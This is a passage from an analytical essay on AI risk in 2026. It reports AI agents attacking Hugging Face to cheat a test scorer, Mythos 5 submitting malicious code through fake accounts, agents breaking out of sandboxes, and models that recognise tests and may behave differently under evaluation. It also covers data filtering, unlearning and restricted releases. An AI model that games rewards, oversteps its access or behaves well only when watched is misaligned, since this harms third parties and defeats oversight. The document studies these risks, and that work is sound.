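More knowledge might have prevented the break-in. The scorer did not check the agents' records in the way they expected. With accurate information about the scorer, they could have submitted the codes they already had. That would still have been cheating on the test, but they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.

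The incident fits the flawed-target explanation better than the conflict that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, in which a superintelligence tries to take the world's resources for itself. These agents were trying to get a passing score, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. That is only partly reassuring, because even this modest aim led hundreds of agents to attack a company unrelated to their task.

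### Other tests that reached real people

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. After a fourth incident came to light, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In all four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected to the internet.

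That is a reasonable excuse for a model, but what happened in a British test the same month was harder to excuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no harm.

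*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a simple mistake about what was real can't fully explain its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, but the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

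The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against what their developers or users intended, across all the major AI companies.

Cybersecurity tests are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because testers ask the agents to attack something and usually switch off the safeguards that come with released models. In a report on Mythos 5.1, a later version, Anthropic says that the unwanted actions it describes occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. They were attempts to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal, and the company found no long-term strategic deception. A rate just under 0.01% could still mean nearly 100,000 cases in a billion responses, so the severity of the worst cases matters most.

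AISI has also looked for *research sabotage*, in which a model secretly spoils work meant to make AI safer. In tests of four Claude models from earlier in 2026, including Mythos Preview, AISI found no case of a model starting such sabotage unprompted. This is evidence against the idea that capable models are already working, together or alone, to escape human control.

### A fault that became rarer

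When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. The incident in Britain suggests that this assessment missed something important.

Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often each broke the rules by using credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, while the later models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.3% and 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Greater capability therefore does not always lead to worse behaviour, since Mythos 5.2 is the most capable of the three and had the lowest rate.

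So developers can apparently reduce a fault while they make a model more capable. But the figures cover three models from one company, which could work on this fault once it knew about it. Three results also can't rule out that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment.

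A fault can also become rarer yet do more total harm. The rate for Mythos 5.2 is about a thirteenth of that for Mythos 5. If each case did twenty times as much damage, the expected damage would rise by more than half, and it would rise further if people gave the newer model more work.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, explains why this is a practical concern. When Mythos Preview came out in the spring, Anthropic considered it the company's best-aligned model but also thought it posed the greatest risk from misalignment. The model could do more harm if it acted on a bad intention, especially because it was so good at hacking. It solved problems in complicated ways that people found hard to check at a glance. Because it needed less help, users also had good reason to let it work unsupervised.

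The last reason is that people may undo an improvement in safety by relying on it. A company that checks 99% of an unreliable agent's actions may check only 1% once the agent seems trustworthy. If the agent then makes a tenth as many mistakes, about ten times as many will get past the company's checks as before, assuming that each check catches every mistake it covers.

### Models that suspect a test

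The low sandbox figures are evidence of good behaviour only if models behave the same way outside tests. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it considered this possibility and badly at all other times. Such a model would misbehave in only 4% of cases in AISI's test and would look much safer than it was. The sandbox figure of 3.1% comes from a different test, so it can't simply be corrected for this effect, but it is low enough that a model's suspicion alone could, in principle, produce it.

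The worst case is unlikely. A model may consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't, or it may recognise the test and behave no differently. It may also behave better when observed, as people often do, without malicious intent. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier Claude model was good at recognising tests, and that Anthropic's researchers concluded its better behaviour under observation wasn't malicious.

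Researchers can look inside a model for signs that suspecting it is being tested affects what it does. Anthropic did this with records of automated tests, and counted the cases in which a model treated the situation as a test and this affected an important choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Unlike the sandbox figures, these get worse in the newest model. The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't say whether suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

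A model that treats a situation as a test could behave better or worse as a result. It may follow the rules more carefully, or it may attack people it classifies as imaginary, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in Britain. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation isn't real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the two organisations' investigations of the incident. Either training has improved the models, or they have become better at recognising tests.

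This question becomes harder to settle as models become more capable. Testers can build more realistic tests, but a more capable model is likely to be better at detecting what is still artificial about them.

### Evidence from older experiments

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025 to see how well the studies supported the fear that an AI system might seek power and resist correction. They divided this fear into eight properties and asked whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had a result that would hold outside the experiment. Three of the researchers scored each study separately, and the majority decided the score.

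They judged six of the properties "weakly plausible":

- agency, the ability to make plans and act on them without help
- goal misgeneralisation, the coin agent's fault of learning a goal that fits only the training situation
- persuasion
- reward hacking
- self-preservation, or resistance to being switched off
- strategic deception, in which a system misleads people in order to get something

"Weakly plausible" means that studies point towards the property but have serious weaknesses. It is not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with several independent demonstrations, although the models may have been repeating a pattern the experiment suggested to them rather than deceiving anyone deliberately. Two studies agreed on reward hacking, and one found that models went from simple cheating to tampering with their own rewards.

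The other two properties had less support. Studies gave conflicting results on whether AI can copy itself to new computers and keep running there. The evidence leaned against models having *situational awareness*, the ability to understand their own circumstances and act on that understanding, partly because a model can repeat facts about itself that it has only memorised. That judgement already looks out of date for the strongest models, given how often Mythos 5.2 suspects it is being tested.

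None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since a responsible researcher can't let an AI system escape just to test whether it can. The attack on Hugging Face accidentally provided some of the missing evidence. It involved planning, deception and reward hacking by systems loose on the real internet, but it was a single incident in an unusual test.

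The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which may have made the evidence look stronger than it is, because striking results attract more attention than null results. Even so, no property received the top grade. The review also leaves open how the six properties would combine, so finding each one weakly plausible does not show that a catastrophe is even weakly plausible.

Uuk and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument, a proof by Turner and colleagues (2021) that, for most goals, an ideal agent does best by keeping many options open, a form of seeking power. This supports the idea that a system might resist being switched off whatever its goal. But the proof is about ideal agents, and real systems learn habits in training that may be far from ideal. The agents at OpenAI that spoiled their own chances to help the group are an example.

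### What models read about AI

Models learn from text that includes novels about murderous robots, news reports of AI incidents and essays about how an AI might deceive its makers. If a model learns how AIs typically behave from such text, warnings about misaligned AI could make the model more likely to be misaligned.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. The models showed more misaligned behaviour in tests when the training text included many added documents about AI systems that behaved badly. Adding documents about AI systems that behaved well reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

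The models were tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the effect may be weaker in systems that go through much more training afterwards. But the result suggests that control depends on what a model learns as well as how much. The large improvement came from adding text rather than removing it, so a model can know more and also behave better.

Training on text about AI may also make models harder to control, because a model trained on hundreds of descriptions of safety tests is presumably better at recognising a test. A developer could leave these descriptions out of the training data, but the model would then have less knowledge of AI safety and be less useful to people who work on it.

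## Whether dangerous knowledge can be left out of a model

Researchers have left dangerous biology out of small models with little measurable harm to their other abilities. The knowledge may not stay out, however, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Results for hacking are less encouraging, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its skill despite cuts to its training data.

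Applying differential technological development to general-purpose models depends on methods like these. They would have to remove dangerous knowledge, preserve useful knowledge of related subjects, and withstand attempts to restore what was removed.

### Filtering whole documents

The simplest method is data filtering before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on biology related to weapons. Their filter has three steps:

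1. An AI model goes through about 24,000 documents on worrying subjects and lists typical terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searches all the training data for these terms. About 92% of documents contain too few of them to need a closer look and go straight into training.
3. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain unwanted material. Documents above a chosen threshold are left out.

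Searching for words takes very little computing, and only about one document in twelve goes through the computationally demanding third step. It used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. For their strictest version, they skipped the third step and discarded every document the word search had flagged. A looser version used all three steps in the last phase of training, which relied on higher-quality text. In that phase, the word search flagged 9.4% of documents but the full filter rejected only 5.0%, so the filter classed as harmless nearly half of the documents that the word search alone would have removed.

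On the standard multiple-choice test of this kind of biology, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance didn't measurably decline across 53 other subjects, including law and history, or on tests of common sense.

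This kind of comparison is needed to find out how much one subject contributes to the rest, and the result favours selective growth. But exam questions can't show whether a model without virology would miss a connection like the one that led to CRISPR. The test of harmless biology also covered only school and college material. O'Brien and colleagues left out virology and medical genetics, where a vaccine researcher would probably notice the loss first, because those subjects overlapped too much with what they were removing.

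### The cost of catching rare documents

A filter that makes few mistakes can still discard a lot of useful text when dangerous documents are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of a million documents, it removes 950 dangerous ones and 19,980 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless documents for each dangerous one. Fifty dangerous documents still get through. A stricter threshold would catch some of them but would also discard more harmless text.

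It matters how much a model can learn from those fifty. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. It also notes that internet text comes in many languages and that whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until after a long and expensive training run.

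### Knowledge supplied after training

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it finds in a web search. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the models received the abstract with the question, they answered well, and filtering made little difference.

This weakens the protection but doesn't remove it. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can search for a page could read it without the model, so the model may add little. That applies more to experts than to beginners, who may need the page explained.

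A company that keeps control of its model could benefit from this limitation by training the model without the dangerous material, putting that material in a separate database, and connecting the database only for trusted users. Such a database would resemble the explicit stores of knowledge that Drexler expects.

### Unlearning

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model. This is called *unlearning*, and it is much cheaper than training a new model. One such method, *circuit breaking*, scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject while leaving its processing of other subjects unchanged.

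Immediately after it was applied, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. It also impaired the models' use of dangerous passages supplied with a question, which filtering can't do. But it held up less well when the researchers trained the models further. Earlier studies had found that people could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology, more than ten times as much training as the unlearning methods withstood. Even further training on unrelated text, which a company might do for ordinary reasons, weakened circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

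This is probably because unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time. The two methods worked best together, though no combination withstood everything the researchers tried.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

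### Filtering single words

A document about something harmless can contain a few dangerous sentences, and a model can learn from them. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the dangerous sentences or remove the harmless text along with them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. A classifier labels each token, and the model isn't trained to predict the unwanted ones. One version of the method leaves those tokens in the text as context, and the other replaces them with a blank marker.

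Rathi and Radford's models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. The researchers therefore used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

They express the effect as a slowdown:

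slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

An unfiltered model could have matched the largest token-filtered model (the version with blank markers) in medicine with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing, and the largest document-filtered model with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct as an unfiltered model's. Their scores in other subjects, including biology, did not noticeably fall.

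The slowdown grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for filtering the training text of much larger models. But it measures how little medicine a model learned from text that was supposed to contain none, so it doesn't mean that someone with the missing text would need 7,000 times as much computing to teach the model medicine.

Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Filtering could have had the opposite effect, since a model that knows nothing about a subject might fail to recognise questions it should refuse. Perhaps a model can recognise a subject without being able to say anything useful about it. If so, a guardrail may need less dangerous knowledge than expected, at least to spot obvious requests.

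### What neighbouring subjects lose

More sensitive tests do find damage to the model's knowledge of biology. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared several ways of removing medical knowledge, including their own. Their method filters out medical documents, but at regular intervals during training it brings some back and adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting them.

The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The three middle columns show how much the model's loss on correct exam answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. Loss is on a logarithmic scale, and a larger rise means the model assigned the correct answers a lower probability. The last column shows how much further medical training the model needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model, relative to document filtering, which is set at 1.

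| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Training needed to restore medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 20.4 |

Outside medicine, every method weakened the models in biology but barely affected them in other subjects. With either kind of filtering alone, the loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine, and with DETER it was about a seventh. Rathi and Radford probably missed this kind of damage because they counted right answers, and a model can give an answer a lower probability but still choose it.

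Medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with biology almost everywhere. Removing something narrower, such as methods for making viruses more contagious, should do less harm to the rest of the model's knowledge, but it may also be harder to do well. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on niche topics or on tendencies such as rudeness. This complicates selective growth, whose supporters would like to remove as little as possible.

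### Models that design proteins

Biologists also use specialised models trained on proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text. Developers usually release these as open-weight models, and some already filter the training data. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and the training data for the open version of ESM3 excludes many viral proteins.

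In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on data without viral proteins, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations on proteins. Larger models are generally better at this. The filtered models got 99% of the usual improvement from greater size on non-viral proteins, but only 36% on viral ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%).

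So filtering was selective, but the average is misleading. In the largest models, filtering mainly damaged predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one that the unfiltered models predicted best. Predictions for some other families hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the average could conclude that filtering had removed a model's knowledge of a virus when it had removed none.

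Predictions about viral proteins are useful to vaccine designers as well as attackers. When both download the same model, filtering can't withhold these predictions from attackers without also withholding them from vaccine designers.

### How long the knowledge stays out

Maiwald and colleagues found that a modest amount of further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, even in the largest models. They calculate that someone with suitable data could also reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with little training. The filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of further training, much more than unlearned models did, but that is only about 1/1,800 of the text on which O'Brien and colleagues first trained them. DETER is also less resistant than it seems, because twenty times a very small amount of training is still a small amount.

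Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of dangerous information from a model can't by itself guarantee that restoring that information will be slow.

Filtering may still stop many people. A beginner who only asks a filtered model for help will get poor answers. The people in the laboratory trial, for example, would have received even worse advice about which pieces of DNA to join if they had used one. Few beginners could collect the right scientific literature and retrain a model on it, and someone who can do that probably needs the model less.

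When a model's weights are public, one skilled person can restore the missing knowledge and share the result for anyone to download. People have already made thousands of versions of open text models with the safeguards disabled, according to Casper and colleagues. The protection therefore depends much more on the skill of the most capable person willing to do this than on the skill of the average user. For a closed model, the company controls any further training, so it matters less whether the protection can withstand retraining, unless someone steals the weights.

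### Several versions from one training run

A company might want to give a vaccine laboratory, but not the public, access to a model with virology knowledge. If it relied on filtering the training data, it would have to train a separate model for each group, which is far too expensive for a frontier model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce versions of a model with and without sensitive knowledge at once. The method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, learns from all the virology text, while the shared part of the network learns from only some batches of it. The shared part also learns from ordinary text, sometimes with a random module switched on so that it learns to work with or without one. After training, the company can switch off the virology module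 for most users.

Roland and colleagues trained models with separate, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Keeping or removing each of the four modules gives 16 possible versions of a model. Producing five versions took a fifth of the training that filtering would have needed, because filtering requires a separate training run for each version. With models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering. They were much better than filtering when some of the training text had no labels, presumably because unlabelled virology text still ended up mostly in the virology module.

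A user who gets past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable can use the abilities of Mythos, because Fable still contains them. If Anthropic kept those abilities in separate modules, it could leave them out of the public version, but it would still have to protect the complete version from theft.

An early test on children's stories also shows how much a model can learn about one subject from text about others. Roland and colleagues trained a model on many kinds of stories but left out all those about a deadline. The model predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through its training. A model that has never read about a dangerous subject may likewise learn much about it from other text.

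### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of these experiments used models with no more than a few billion parameters. Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion, more than 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. The company said it didn't want its open-weight models to push the limits of hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed security material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

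Moonshot then published results with and without the cuts, which few developers do. Its test measured whether models could find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

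The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model, K3, which had solved 33%. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool than K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier.

Independent tests support the same conclusion. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found K3 well below the leading models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model had matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and no open-weight model had reached its level before. AISI had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months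 behind the best closed ones at hacking, and it says this gap has broadly held. So the cuts did not obviously leave K3.1 Pro further behind than an open model would normally be. Moonshot did keep to its stated aim, since stronger closed models were already available.

This is only a partial test of data filtering. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a summary of Moonshot's announcement, Maier (2026) explains that the new model builds on K3 and that Moonshot made the cuts in the later stages of training. The new model presumably retained anything K3 had learned about security at the start. Filtering from the beginning might have achieved more, but it would have required training a new 3-trillion-parameter model.

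Filtering has also worked poorly in other large models. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suspect that details of the method matter a great deal. But developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily work out why some attempts succeed and others fail.

### Why attack and defence are hard to separate in software

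The Kimi result also reflects the subject, because fixing software and attacking it draw on much of the same knowledge. Suppose a program reserves space for a 20-letter name but doesn't check how many letters the user types. A model that helps programmers should notice this flaw. The programmer can then add a check, but an attacker can use the same information to look for a long name that makes the program misbehave. Noticing the flaw takes an understanding of how programs work and doesn't require a hacking manual. The programmer may also want to try the attack, to see how serious the flaw is and whether the new check stops it.

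Removing documents about security leaves most of the skill in place. Maier reports that K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot did more of the later training, and that the company traced the rise partly to security material mixed in with its general data. To remove the ability completely, a developer might have to make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

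Biology differs from software because much of it consists of facts that nobody could work out from general principles. Researchers did experiments to learn which mutations help a particular virus spread, and a model that has never read the results can't easily reconstruct them. A model can make up for a missing fact about software by experimenting on a copy of the program, but it can't do the same in virology without a laboratory.

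Some hacking skills are easier to separate. Attackers hide from security software, spread through a company's network and lock its files for ransom after they have found a flaw, and ordinary programmers rarely need to do any of these things. A developer could leave out training tasks that reward these steps and keep tasks that reward finding and repairing flaws. This would mainly hurt security teams that test an organisation by attacking it as a criminal would. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders check their own software, especially old systems that get little attention.

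Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Modular training doesn't settle the question either, because Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well small models predicted such papers, not whether the models could hack into systems. A strong programming model might still be able to hack with that module switched off. To limit hacking, developers can probably do more by controlling who can use a model than by controlling what it learns, but they can control access only while they keep the weights private.

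## Whether responsible use can be secured

Restricting access to a dangerous ability protects people only if everyone who has that ability restricts it. As more companies and governments build powerful models, the chance that all of them will act responsibly falls, even if each one is likely to.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose N organisations each hold a dangerous model, and each has a probability p of making a disastrous misjudgement, such as giving the wrong people access. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

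1 − (1 − p)^N

If each organisation has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5% with five organisations and 63% with 100. To lower the figure for 100 organisations to 1%, each would have to cut its chance to about 0.01%. The risk also builds up over time. If each of five organisations has a 1% chance every year, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 40%.

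AI companies' mistakes may not be independent. They use similar methods and read the same research, so they could all overlook the same danger. If their mistakes are linked in this way, the chance of at least one disaster is lower than the formula gives, but several companies might fail at once.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions are not enough to secure responsible use. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, and each estimates its value with some random error. If the action would do more harm than good, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to go ahead.

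In one of their examples, the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards action, but the most optimistic person determines what happens, however sensible the average estimate is. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, who imported a dozen or two and expected them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

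Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence with the others, or consider what it would mean if their own estimate were the most optimistic. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever their estimate of the action's value is above 0, but one of four people able to act should do so only if it is above 1. An AI company could apply this when it wants to publish a model's weights but every other company with a similar model has decided not to.

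An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without waiting for society's consent. The original model is consistent with this view, because if many people can take a beneficial action, somebody probably will. Most software releases are probably beneficial. The warning matters most for releases that nobody can undo and that could do far more harm than a typical release does good.

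### Giving defenders access first

The best-documented attempt at a cautious release began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to offer to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

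By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is good evidence that early access helps defenders, although the count comes from the company that ran the programme, and the flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Anthropic says the slow part is now checking the flaws, reporting them to the people responsible for fixing them and getting repairs installed.

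The company then added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and health care. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need such tools. At 150 every two months, reaching 100,000 would take more than a century. The company plans to move faster, but a small hospital with unusual old software could still wait a long time.

Restricted access to Mythos Preview also failed on launch day, when a small group that met in a private chat channel got in by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one leak would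 be 87%. But an intruder of this kind gets only temporary use of the model, because Anthropic still holds the weights and can close the account once it notices. Anthropic also now keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

### A missing safeguard found before release

Outside testers can find faults a developer has missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation tested OpenAI's newest model in the three weeks before its release on 17 November.

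OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers that block such requests regardless of how the model would respond. SecureBio tested several versions, including one without the biological classifiers, which showed how often the model itself refused. The testers asked this version for help getting dangerous genetic sequences past the screening software that DNA sellers use. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request at this stage of testing, but the new one refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still explained how to avoid detection, and a user could apply that explanation to the original sequence.

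SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported the problem four days later. By 6 November OpenAI had supplied a new version that refused every request in the test.

The public would have had some protection anyway, because the versions with all safeguards on refused every request throughout. The repair restored a second layer of protection. If one attack in 100 got past the classifiers, the early version would have helped with almost every one that did. The repaired version would probably do much better, but OpenAI knew which behaviour had failed, so a perfect score on the same test is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new one.

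The test also bears on how far society can rely on its institutions when a developer fails. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the screening task. DNA screening is one of the main protections against someone who has obtained dangerous knowledge, but the model that supplied the knowledge could also help that person defeat the screening. Screening is therefore less independent of the developer's safeguards than it looks.

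### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company found high levels of deception in the model, which was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first.

So a leading company will sometimes give up a planned product on safety grounds, even with rivals close behind. But the sacrifice was modest, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the announcement. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. We can't tell from this case what the company would do if meeting its standard took a year.

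Cancelling a release also does nothing about models a company uses internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring. It delayed certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August under stricter requirements. These measures address the right problem, but they are much harder for outsiders to check than a product on sale.

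### How far behind open-weight models are

A careful developer can delay the spread of an ability only until somebody else publishes a model that has it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding when a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

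How far open models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at four months. In hacking, the gap was six to seven months in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, which would make those models look better than they are. Companies also have unreleased models, so open models are further behind the best existing systems than any of these figures show.

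Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about five months. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but a US government testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. A browser company can repair its software several times in five months, but a health service can't replace thousands of old machines that quickly.

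Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't correct a mistake. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could have taken down its own copy, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have had it.

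Publishing weights also changes N in the formula from the number of developers to the number of people who obtain the model. If three million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of using a model to cause a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 95%. This is a strong argument against publishing a model capable of causing a disaster, but it doesn't apply to models like gpt-oss, which lack that capability.

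### Whether companies can judge themselves

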